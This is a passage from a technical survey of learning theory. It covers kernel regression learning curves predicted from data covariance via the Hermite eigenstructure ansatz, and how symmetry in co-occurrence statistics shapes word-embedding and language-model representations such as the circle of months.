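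*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) analyses the simplest unwhitened case, in which one direction has a larger variance than all the others. The label is $\beta\cdot x$ for a unit vector $\beta$. Small weights first grow along $\Sigma_{yx}$, which is $\Sigma\beta$ instead of $\beta$, as it would be for whitened inputs. In one simulation, the high-variance direction had 21 times the variance of the others and lay at 73 degrees to $\beta$. This put $\Sigma_{yx}$ 9 degrees from the high-variance direction and 64 degrees from $\beta$. Growth along $\Sigma_{yx}$ removed about 71 per cent of the loss. The network then turned towards $\beta$ more slowly, because the remaining error lay in a direction where the inputs vary much less. Two coupled equations closely reproduced the simulated path. This slower second phase disappears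 if the high-variance direction is parallel or perpendicular to $\beta$.

Watanabe and colleagues say that exact solutions are usually unavailable for general covariances, though some structure can remain. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) initializes deep linear networks in a particular form in which the modes affect each other only through a single number that sets the speed of every mode.

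If there are more examples than coordinates and training runs to the end, the covariance affects the order in which the network learns the parts of the final linear function, but not the function itself. With fewer examples than coordinates, the covariance also affects the error on new data. Watanabe and colleagues derive a formula for this error, which is a special case of one that applies to kernels in general. With three times as many coordinates as examples and the same 21-fold variance, the error as a share of the label variance is 0.67 when the target is at right angles to the special direction, 0.22 at 73 degrees, and 0.011 when the two coincide.

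### The test error of kernel regression

Kernel ridge regression predicts the label of a new input $x$ as

$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top(K + \delta I)^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ is the table of similarities between the $n$ training inputs, $k(x)$ lists the similarities between them and $x$, and $\delta \ge 0$, the ridge, limits how closely the function fits the training labels. A function $\phi$ is an eigenfunction of the kernel, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if

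$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\phi(x')\big] = \lambda\,\phi(x).$$

The average is over the data distribution, so the same kernel has different eigenfunctions on photographs and on Gaussian noise. We can choose the eigenfunctions so that $\phi_i\phi_j$ averages to 1 if $i=j$ and to 0 otherwise. Any reasonable target is then a sum $\sum_i v_i\phi_i$ with coefficients $v_i$.

The eigenvalues and coefficients determine the test error approximately. First one solves

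$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = n$$

for the number $\kappa$. Each term $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ is the share of the coefficient $v_i$ that the regression recovers on average. The shares add up to at most $n$, so the examples can pay for only so much learning, and functions with large eigenvalues come first. The mean squared error on new labels is then about

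$$\frac{n}{n - \sum_i\big(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\big)^2}\;\left[\sum_i\Big(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\Big)^2v_i^2 + \epsilon^2\right],$$

where $\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The bracket contains what the regression has failed to learn, and the factor in front accounts for fitting noise and unlearned parts of the target.

Several groups have derived this formula by treating the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. The eigenfunctions can't be independent, since $z$ and $z^2-1$ are both functions of $z$. The formula becomes exact only in a limit of many examples and many similar eigenvalues, but in experiments it has been accurate with modest numbers of examples.

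Theorists often assume that eigenvalues follow a power law, $\lambda_i = i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$. Without ridge or noise, the first equation then gives

$$\kappa \approx \Big(\frac{C}{n}\Big)^{a}, \qquad C = \frac{\pi/a}{\sin(\pi/a)},$$

and the factor in front of the bracket is $a$. For $a=2$, about the first $0.64n$ eigenfunctions have eigenvalues above $\kappa$. If the squared coefficients fall like $i^{-b}$, with $b$ between 1 and $1+2a$, the test error falls like $n^{-(b-1)}$. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples when $b = 1.5$ and ten times as many when $b=2$. The exponent of this learning curve does not contain $a$ at all, so measuring the eigenvalues alone will not predict it.

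### The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz

Applying the formula to photographs requires the kernel's eigenfunctions on photographs, which researchers usually compute numerically from a large table of similarities. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) propose writing them down from the covariance instead. They call this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. An ansatz is a form that one assumes first and tests afterwards.

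It covers kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product, which include the kernels of very wide fully connected networks. On inputs of equal length, such a kernel is a power series

$$K(x,x') = \sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(x\cdot x')^\ell.$$

The numbers $c_\ell$ are its level coefficients, which Karkada and colleagues compute for the typical length of an input. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction and $z_i$ the coordinate in that direction divided by its standard deviation. For any choice of orders $\alpha = (\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\dots)$ with sum $|\alpha|$, the ansatz gives the eigenvalue and eigenfunction

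$$\lambda_\alpha = c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}, \qquad \phi_\alpha = \prod_i h_{\alpha_i}(z_i),$$

where the $h_k$ are the Hermite polynomials from the Gaussian theorems. The function $h_2(z_1)\,h_1(z_3)$, for example, has eigenvalue $c_3\gamma_1^2\gamma_3$.

The idea is easiest to follow in one dimension, with inputs of variance $\gamma$ and the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2\sigma^2}$. When the width $\sigma$ is large, the kernel is approximately an inner product of the features $1,\ x/\sigma,\ x^2/(\sqrt2\,\sigma^2)$ and so on, each much smaller than the last. The first eigenfunction is therefore nearly constant and the second nearly proportional to $x$. The third must involve $x^2$, which is not orthogonal to the constant. Making it orthogonal and normalizing it gives $(x^2/\gamma - 1)/\sqrt2$, which is $h_2$, with eigenvalue $\gamma^2/\sigma^4$. Higher orders work the same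 way.

In this case the exact eigenvalues are known. They shrink by a constant factor with each order, and the ansatz gives $\gamma/\sigma^2$ for this factor.

| Kernel width, for inputs of variance 1 | Factor from the ansatz | Exact factor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.382 |

At width 1 the ansatz gives all orders the same eigenvalue, although the true ones fall by a factor of 2.6 each time.

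Karkada and colleagues prove two theorems, both for Gaussian data with any covariance. In the first, the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the Gaussian kernel approach those of the ansatz as the kernel gets wider. In the second, the same holds for a kernel that depends only on $x\cdot x'$ and whose level coefficients are each at most $\varepsilon$ times the previous one, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, with an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. The kernel tends to a constant in both limits, but the theorems still give the relative sizes of the remaining eigenvalues, which determine what the regression learns beyond an average.

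### A cubic that comes before a linear function

Suppose the level coefficients for orders one, two and three are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the data have two principal directions. The table gives the predicted eigenvalues for two covariances.

| Function | Variances 1 and 0.1 | Variances 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1(z_1)$, linear in the first direction | 1 | 0.5 |
| $h_2(z_1)$, quadratic in the first | 0.5 | 0.125 |
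| $h_3(z_1)$, cubic in the first | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| $h_1(z_2)$, linear in the second | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $h_1(z_1)\,h_1(z_2)$, their product | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The regression learns a cubic function of the strong direction before a linear function of the weak one when the variances are unequal, but it learns both linear functions first when they are equal. If learning goes from simple functions to complicated ones, as people often say, then simplicity here depends on the covariance as well as the degree of the polynomial.

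These coefficients fall much more slowly than the theorems require, so the order needs checking. One can solve the eigenvalue problem directly for Gaussian data and a kernel with only these terms and a constant. In the unequal case, the cubic has an eigenvalue of about 0.148 and the weak linear function has one of about 0.112. The order stays the same, but the ratio is 1.3 instead of 2.

When the variances follow a power law, polynomials of different degrees are mixed together in the ranking by predicted eigenvalue. For example, with $\gamma_i = 1/i$ and $c_2/c_1 = 0.1$, 246 quadratic functions have predicted eigenvalues at least as large as that of the linear function in the thousandth direction.

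### Tests on images

Karkada and colleagues first compared the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with numerical ones for a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m, a Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|/\sigma}$, on SVHN, and the kernel of a wide ReLU network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-5m contains more than five million images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. In all three cases the predicted eigenvalues were close to the numerical ones. Because eigenfunctions with similar eigenvalues can mix, they compared groups of eigenfunctions instead of single ones, and these mostly matched too.

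They then predicted learning curves, which show test error against the number of training examples. For targets that are a single Hermite polynomial of the image's principal coordinates, they predicted both the curves and the number of examples needed to bring the error below 0.5. For real labels, they used two-way divisions such as vehicles versus animals in CIFAR-5m and even versus odd digits in SVHN. The predictions closely matched the measured curves across several kernels. When they replaced the measured covariance with equal variances in every direction, the predictions were clearly wrong, so the agreement depends on the covariance.

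The paper's title refers to predictions "from only raw data statistics", and for real labels these statistics include the labels. The test-error formula requires the target's coefficients, and Karkada and colleagues estimated 30,000 of them from 80,000 labelled images. On Gaussian data, one could estimate each coefficient by averaging the polynomial times the label. On images the polynomials are not quite orthogonal, so this method counts part of the target several times. Karkada and colleagues therefore made the polynomials orthogonal on the sample, one after another, before measuring the coefficients. They acknowledge that finding the full expansion of the target is as hard as learning it. So one can't use the method to predict how many labels a task will need before labelling anything, but the same set of coefficients works for every kernel of this type.

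The paper also tests the obvious alternative, computing the eigenfunctions from a table of similarities between 25,000 images. Its predictions got worse as the number of training examples approached 25,000, a problem the ansatz does not have.

Some of the agreement required changing the images. For the Laplace and ReLU kernels, Karkada and colleagues partly whitened the images and scaled each to length one. Without the scaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real labels failed. These results therefore concern images that were brought closer to the theory's assumptions, though by a much milder change than full whitening.

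### When the ansatz fails

Karkada and colleagues gave three conditions for their predictions to hold and violated each in turn. The first is that $c_\ell$ be much larger than $\gamma_1c_{\ell+1}$, so that each order dominates the next. To violate it, they narrowed a Gaussian kernel on Gaussian data, and the predictions failed at a width of about 1, much as in the one-dimensional calculation.

For kernels that are not smooth where the two inputs coincide, such as the Laplace and ReLU kernels, the inputs must also have similar lengths, because the ansatz uses only the kernel's values on a sphere. For Gaussian data this holds when the effective dimension $(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2/\sum_i\gamma_i^2$, which Lai and colleagues also use in their theorem on a single ReLU neuron, is large. A value of about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel. The original CIFAR-5m images have a value of only about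 9, but the ansatz still works on them with the Gaussian kernel, which is smooth.

Even in high dimension, the formula cannot be exact for these kernels, because their level coefficients grow so fast with the order that the predicted eigenvalues eventually rise and their sum is infinite. Karkada and colleagues cut the series off, usually at an order between 5 and 10, and treat the rest of the kernel as extra ridge. This works in their experiments, but they have no proof for it. The difficult cases include the ReLU kernel, which is the one that describes a neural network.

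Biases also matter for this kernel. In their experiments with it, the initial biases had three or four times the variance of the weights, which has the same effect as widening a Gaussian kernel. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, their formulas give $c_3 = 0$ and zero for every higher odd order, so its kernel can't learn a cubic function of the strong direction, whatever the covariance of the data.

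The last condition is that the data be "Gaussian enough". The leading principal coordinates of CIFAR-10 have roughly bell-shaped histograms. Those of SVHN are less Gaussian and those of MNIST less still, and the predictions get worse in the same order. The predictions are worst for a table of mushroom characteristics. Karkada and colleagues do not define how Gaussian the data must be, so one has to test the ansatz on each new dataset.

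### Networks that learn features

These results describe a neural network only while it stays in the kernel regime. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are close to this regime during fine-tuning, but networks in ordinary training from scratch usually are not. Karkada and colleagues therefore trained feature-learning ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons. They trained each network to fit one Hermite polynomial, on either Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m, and recorded how long it took to reach an error of 0.1.

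The eigenvalues predicted well the order in which the networks learned the polynomials. The training time was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, whereas in the kernel regime it is proportional to $\lambda^{-1}$. A polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore takes about ten times as long to learn, rather than a hundred times. On Gaussian data, changing the depth, width, step size or batch size did not change the exponent. Pushing the networks further into feature learning reduced the exponent's magnitude to about 0.4.

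The exponent of one half is an experimental finding, but for linear functions Saxe and colleagues' equations explain it. The modes of a linear network stay separate on unwhitened data if each lies along a principal direction. A linear target of variance one in a direction of variance $\gamma$ has a correlation of $\sqrt\gamma$ with the input, so $s = \sqrt\gamma$ and the learning time is proportional to $\gamma^{-1/2}$. For higher orders, the exponent similarly agrees with the single-index theory. With $d$ equal variances of $1/d$, a polynomial of order $k$ has an eigenvalue proportional to $d^{-k}$, which suggests a learning time proportional to $d^{k/2}$. The growth equation for the overlap gives the same power for $k\ge3$, once it is adjusted for the shorter inputs.

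In the linear network, the order of learning also depends on the target's coefficients. If the coefficient is $v$ instead of 1, the strength of the mode is $v\sqrt\gamma$. Suppose one output depends on a direction of variance 1 with coefficient 0.1, and another output depends on a direction of variance 0.1 with coefficient 1. The strengths are 0.1 and 0.32, so the linear network learns the lower-variance direction first. Kernel regression learns the higher-variance direction first, regardless of the coefficients. Karkada and colleagues gave every target the same variance and trained a separate network on each, so their experiment could not show this difference. On real labels, where the coefficients vary widely, an order predicted from the eigenvalues alone may well be wrong.

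### What is proved, measured and assumed

For kernel regression, predicting test error from the covariance matrix takes two steps. The first finds the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, whose stated form is proved for Gaussian data when the kernel is wide or fast-decaying. The second predicts the test error from the eigenvalues. It assumes that the eigenfunctions act like independent Gaussian variables, and the support for applying it to realistic problems comes from earlier experiments.

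Only part of the link between the theory and the data is measured. The covariance comes directly from the images and the coefficients from the true labels. The images are judged to be close enough to Gaussian from histograms of a few coordinates, but their joint distribution can be non-Gaussian even if every coordinate has a bell-shaped histogram.

No theorem supports the approximation link for images. The second theorem bounds the error when the kernel departs from the ideal one, but it still assumes Gaussian data, and Karkada and colleagues leave a proof for real datasets as an open problem. The evidence for the link is that the predicted curves match the measured ones, which is also the prediction check. This check is strong for kernel regression. For networks that learn features, it covers only training times on targets the experimenters chose, and nobody has used the ansatz to predict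 such a network's test error on real labels.

A reader can test the ansatz on a new dataset with a few thousand examples. At least the first few hundred eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, divided by the number of examples, should match $c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$. If they don't, repeating the comparison on Gaussian samples with the same covariance helps identify the cause. A poor match on those samples too means the kernel is too narrow or the effective dimension is too low, while a good match means the real data are not Gaussian enough.

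The most informative test for a network compares a cubic in the strongest direction with a linear function in a direction weak enough that the linear function has the smaller predicted eigenvalue. The reader can scale both targets to variance one and train a separate network with biases on each. The cubic should take fewer steps to learn. If the linear function consistently takes fewer, the network is learning in order of polynomial degree, and the measured covariance does not predict what it learns first.

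## Predicting word representations from co-occurrence counts

For networks that learn features, the measured covariance of a set of images has so far predicted only the order in which the networks learn certain targets. Word-embedding models also learn features, and for them a measurable matrix predicts almost the whole learned solution. A word-embedding model gives each word in its vocabulary a vector, called an embedding, of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Word2vec, the best-known of these models, trains on a large body of text, moving words' vectors closer together when the words often appear near each other.

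Such a model learns only from how often pairs of words occur together. Two texts with the same pair counts give the same embeddings, apart from the randomness of training, even if one of the texts is nonsense. A data model therefore has to describe only a table of counts, not language as a whole, which makes the data link much easier to check than for photographs.

### From counts to vectors

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$ by itself. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

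$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry is 0 for words that co-occur as often as expected by chance, 1 for words that co-occur three times as often, and −2 for words that never co-occur. It is close to the pointwise mutual information, $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, unless the association is strong. For words that co-occur twice as often as expected by chance, the entry is 0.67 and the pointwise mutual information is 0.69. For words that co-occur a hundred times as often, the values are 1.96 and 4.6.

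Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result by Karkada, Simon and others. It shows that word2vec approximately minimises $\|WW^\top - M^\star\|^2$, where row $i$ of $W$ is the embedding of word $i$. Gradient descent on this problem reaches the best solution with high probability, and linear algebra gives that solution directly. If $\phi_\mu$ is the eigenvector of $M^\star$ with the $\mu$-th largest eigenvalue $\lambda_\mu$, then coordinate $\mu$ of word $i$ is

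$$W_{i\mu} = \phi_\mu(i)\,\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}.$$

A model with 100 dimensions keeps the 100 strongest eigenvectors. The solution is unique only up to a rotation of all the word vectors, which leaves the distances between them unchanged.

With one vector per word, $WW^\top$ cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the model never learns the eigenvectors that need them. Word2vec has two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour, so it can learn negative eigenvalues too. This is why the formula uses an absolute value, and "largest" means largest in absolute value. But many different pairs of vector sets then fit equally well, and the formula holds when training starts with one set as a rotated copy of the other.

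### Why months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words naming times or places, $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ depends only on the distance between the times or places. They call this translation symmetry. Under this assumption, January and February should be as strongly associated as June and July.

Four seasons are enough to see the consequence. Suppose $M^\star$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the eigenvectors are

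$$(1,1,1,1), \qquad (1,0,-1,0), \qquad (0,1,0,-1), \qquad (1,-1,1,-1),$$

with eigenvalues 1.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The first is the same for every season and disappears when one subtracts the average embedding. The next two place the seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which lie on a circle in calendar order. The last moves them alternately up and down and bends the circle into a saddle. Other values than 0.4 and 0.1 would change the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors.

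For the twelve months of the year, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves with one cycle per year, two cycles per year, and so on. Networks trained on modular addition learn waves because of the same kind of symmetry, which that task guarantees. For months, the symmetry has to be present in the text.

The size of each wave depends on how quickly the association falls with distance. On Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential fits well. They let the year run from −1 to 1 and use the kernel $C(\Delta) = \sum_n e^{-|\Delta+2n|/\sigma}$, where the sum is there because a mention of January near April may mean last January or next January. With many evenly spaced words, the wave that goes round $n$ times a year has amplitude

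$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\pi^2n^2\sigma^2}}.$$

With a width of $\sigma = 1/3$, the association falls by a factor of $e$ every two months. The table lists the first three amplitudes for this width and the exact values for only twelve words.

| Turns per year | Amplitude, many words | Amplitude, twelve months | Share of the variance between months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 50% |
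| 2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 12% |

A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a circle, and a third direction adds the saddle.

The squared amplitudes are proportional to the eigenvalues, so the first pair of eigenvalues should be 2.4 times as large as the second. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the eigenvalues for the names of the months on 17 million words of Wikipedia. They obtained 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second, so the first pair is on average 2.3 times as large. Nobody fitted the width of 1/3 to these data, so the close match is partly luck. The difference between 2.17 and 1.59 is more informative, because exact symmetry would make the two equal.

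### Years, places and the measured counts

Karkada and colleagues used a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia with 2.72 billion words and a vocabulary of the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted word pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. The association between two months depended mainly on the interval between them, and the exponential matched it except when a month was paired with itself. That exception adds roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue, which keeps their order but changes the ratios between amplitudes.

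Some words do not fit the assumption. "May" is usually a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the directions for the months. Storan and colleagues instead kept only its occurrences next to a number or another month, 16 per cent of the total. This raised the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings of the months from 0.90 to 0.96.

Historical years do not wrap around, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles between the first year and the last. With the same width of 1/3, the first three waves complete 0.78, 1.16 and 1.67 cycles, with amplitudes of 0.63, 0.52 and 0.41. The first two trace an open loop, and the higher-frequency waves add the ripples that other researchers had noticed in language models. The Wikipedia embeddings for 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars. The symmetry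 requires years to be interchangeable, but the war years are not, because so many articles cover them.

These curves also explain why a linear formula can recover the year from an embedding. A straight line can be written as a sum of such waves, called a Fourier series. In the periodic version of the theory, the first two components leave 39 per cent of the variance in position unexplained, and the first ten leave 11 per cent. With $r$ components, the unexplained share falls roughly in proportion to $1/r$ on a line but only $1/\sqrt r$ on a map, so halving it takes about twice as many components on a line and four times as many on a map. For the years 1900 to 2020, the training error of linear probes on Wikipedia embeddings fell at about the predicted rate.

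American states are not evenly spaced, so no formula gives the eigenvectors for them. Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically from a kernel that depends only on the distance between states, and they chose its two parameters by eye. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, as do the strongest patterns in the embeddings.

Two details limit what these comparisons show about word2vec. Karkada and colleagues obtained the embeddings by computing eigenvectors of $M^\star$, without running word2vec, so the comparisons test the symmetry but assume the eigenvector result. Their simplest theorems also assume that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, while on Wikipedia about half are negative. They give a version of the assumption that allows negative eigenvalues, but estimating its kernel requires the counts for the whole vocabulary, so they fitted the simpler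 kernel. This usually gets the overall size of the amplitudes wrong, although the relative sizes appear to be right.

### Deleting the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on the counts between months. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the matrix. They set all 144 entries between months to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and left every other entry unchanged. In the resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted counts.

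Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. In their model, the time of year $t$ is a latent variable, one that the text does not state but that affects which words appear. Word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$ and appears with probability

$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,\big(1 + g(t-t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over $t$ gives a co-occurrence that depends only on $t_i - t_j$. The symmetry is then a consequence of the model and no longer a separate assumption. For example, if the frequency of every word swings by 50 per cent around its average as a cosine, two words with the same peak meet 12.5 per cent more often than chance, and two words with opposite peaks 12.5 per cent less.

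The geometry survives because an eigenvector satisfies

$$\phi(i) = \frac1\lambda\sum_j M^\star_{ij}\,\phi(j),$$

so the coordinate of a month is a weighted sum over all words. Suppose 1,000 words, including the months, are evenly spread over the year and follow the exponential kernel of width 1/3. The twelve months then contribute only a little over 1 per cent of the sum for the once-a-year wave, and deleting their part hardly moves them. Karkada and colleagues prove the general statement for a fixed number of dimensions. As the number of seasonal words grows, the eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion, while the deletion always affects the same few entries.

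The circle depends on the embeddings having a limited number of dimensions. If $M^\star$ had no negative eigenvalues, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce every entry, including the zeros, and the circle would disappear.

The proof concerns large numbers of seasonal words, but ten were enough to restore the circle when Karkada and colleagues factorised a small matrix of only these words and the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words because their embeddings were similar to those of the months, so it is not very surprising that these words worked. Random words are a fairer test, and adding more of them also reduced the error, though more slowly.

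### Analogies from yes-or-no attributes

Researchers first developed this account of robustness for analogies. In many embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives conditions on the co-occurrence counts under which such relations hold exactly. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the relations from a factorisation of the pointwise mutual information, with explicit error terms. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) adds a model of how suitable counts might arise.

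They describe each word by $d$ attributes with the value $+1$ or $-1$, such as royal or not and feminine or not. Each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by a factor that depends only on their values for that attribute. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = \delta + \sum_k \eta_k\,(\alpha_i^k + \alpha_j^k) + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k,$$

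where $\alpha_i^k$ is attribute $k$ of word $i$ and the other letters are constants. Every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the attributes. The attributes of "king" minus those of "man" plus those of "woman" are those of "queen", so the same holds exactly for the embeddings.

Without the logarithm, the analogy can fail. Suppose the ratio $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ is the product of two factors, one for each attribute. The first is 1.5 if the two words agree on being royal and 0.5 if they disagree, and the second is 1.3 if they agree on being feminine and 0.7 if they disagree. The matrix of these ratios for the four words has eigenvalues 4, 2, 1.2 and 0.6. The first three eigenvectors are the constant and the two attributes, and the analogy is exact in an embedding with these three dimensions. The fourth eigenvector is the product of the attributes.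 Adding it to the embedding makes the analogy fail, because "king" − "man" + "woman" is then 1.55 from "queen" but only 1.34 from "king".

Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Embeddings from the logarithm of the ratios were more accurate than those from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off instead of falling as the number of dimensions grew. In the model, analogies also persisted despite noise, the loss of most of the vocabulary and the deletion of the word pairs that form the analogy. Chiang and coauthors had previously removed sentences containing such pairs from real text and found that the analogies persisted.

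Real words have both kinds of property. Karkada and colleagues combined the two models and proved that season and attributes occupy separate directions if they affect co-occurrence independently. The same representations can therefore contain both the circle for the months and the parallelograms for analogies.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries by assuming that a group of operations rearranges the words without changing $M^\star$. The embeddings then consist of entries of the group's irreducible representations, which also take the place of waves in networks trained on group operations. For months, the group consists of shifts around a circle.

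Their second case is the 24 major and minor triads in Bach's 371 chorales. One can move every chord up by the same number of semitones, or apply an inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. The theory predicts two interleaved circles of equal radius, one for the major chords and one for the minor. In the strongest plane, each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees, so a fifth (seven semitones) turns it by 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths.

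Assuming the full symmetry reduces the matrix's 300 separate entries to 19 free numbers, which explain 82.2 per cent of the variance in the entries. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. Assuming only the shift symmetry leaves 26 free numbers and explains slightly more, 83.0 per cent. The closest equivalent of the earlier assumption, "depends only on distance", explains 43.5 per cent, so that assumption would not have been good enough here.

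The predicted and actual chord embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in the strongest plane. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Storan and colleagues estimated the 19 numbers from the same matrix that gave the embeddings. In a better test, they estimated the numbers from some of the chorales and predicted the embeddings obtained from the rest. Using the symmetry, they needed 12 chorales to make a prediction that otherwise took about 50.

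The last case is the night sky, where the symmetry consists of all rotations of a sphere. The predicted patterns are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had recorded the internal activations of seven language models for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In five of the models, Storan and colleagues found the harmonics in the predicted order, with slower variation across the sky coming first. For Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the angle between two objects explained 49 per cent of the variation in how similar their activations were. Across all seven models, the share ranged from 7 to 58 per cent.

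Evidence that the text has this symmetry is weaker. The 17 million words of Wikipedia showed no sign of it, partly because many star names have other meanings. Four old observing guides did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. But Storan and colleagues had chosen these four from 24 books because their co-occurrences correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects. That cosine is the slowest harmonic pattern, so they had selected the books for the structure they then found. The next set of harmonics is a more independent test, and gave a similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.27 for shuffled positions. Storan and colleagues suggest that language models are trained on far more text of this kind, which is plausible but untested.

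### From word embeddings to language models

The theorems cover embeddings that factorise a co-occurrence matrix, but for large language models there are only observations. Karkada and colleagues gave the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its activations at the last word. When plotted, the activations formed a circle for the months and a rippled curve for the years, which looked much like the predictions.

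Some features of the activations do not come from co-occurrence. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For the states, Karkada and colleagues had to discard the strongest pattern, which mostly separated names like "West Virginia" that the model splits into two pieces. Activations also depend on context, whereas a word embedding has one vector for each word. When the prompt is only the name of a month, "May" stays out of place in every layer. With the longer prompt, it moves towards its position on the circle over successive layers.

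Two lines of work suggest that the theory may carry over to language models. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model of next-word prediction and finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics. However, its exact solutions are for squared loss, while language models train with cross-entropy.

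A language model might also learn to arrange the months in a circle because this helps it answer questions such as which month comes five months after November, whatever the co-occurrence counts are. This explanation and the one based on counts predict the same order of months in ordinary text, so we can't tell which is right by finding the circle in more models.

Storan and colleagues' comparisons with networks also do not test whether co-occurrence counts produced the representations. For ChordBERT, a small network trained on chord sequences, they estimated the kernel from the network's activations and obtained a cosine similarity of 0.91. This shows that the activations have the symmetry, but not that the counts produced it. For the language models, they compared the activations with true positions in the sky, again without using counts from the training text. The prompts had also asked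 about proximity in the sky.

A more convincing test would be to count co-occurrences in a language model's public training text and predict the relative sizes of the circles before looking at any activations. An even better test would be to train two small models, one on normal text and one on text in which the names of the months are permuted everywhere except in passages about the order of the calendar. If the circle in the second model follows the permuted order, the counts are the cause, but if it follows the calendar order, the model has learned that order from those passages or from using it. Training a model on text with no sentence that contains two months would show whether the robustness also carries over.

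The data link is much easier to check. The twelve months form 66 pairs, which can be grouped by the interval between the months, from one month to six. In a corpus with the symmetry, the interval should explain most of the variation in $M^\star$ between pairs, whereas it would explain roughly 8 per cent if the months were put in a random order. The eigenvalues should also come in nearly equal pairs. If the interval explains little of the variation, or the eigenvalues within a pair differ widely, the assumption does not hold for that corpus, and a circle in a network trained on it needs another explanation.

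## Hierarchical models of images and text

The theory of word embeddings reduces a text to counts of word pairs, and the patch models represent each feature by one fixed vector. Real sentences and photographs seem to have more layers of structure. Words form phrases, which form clauses, and a face contains eyes, which consist of edges. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a data model, the random hierarchy model, to find out how many examples a network needs when it has to build its features out of simpler ones.

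### A small grammar

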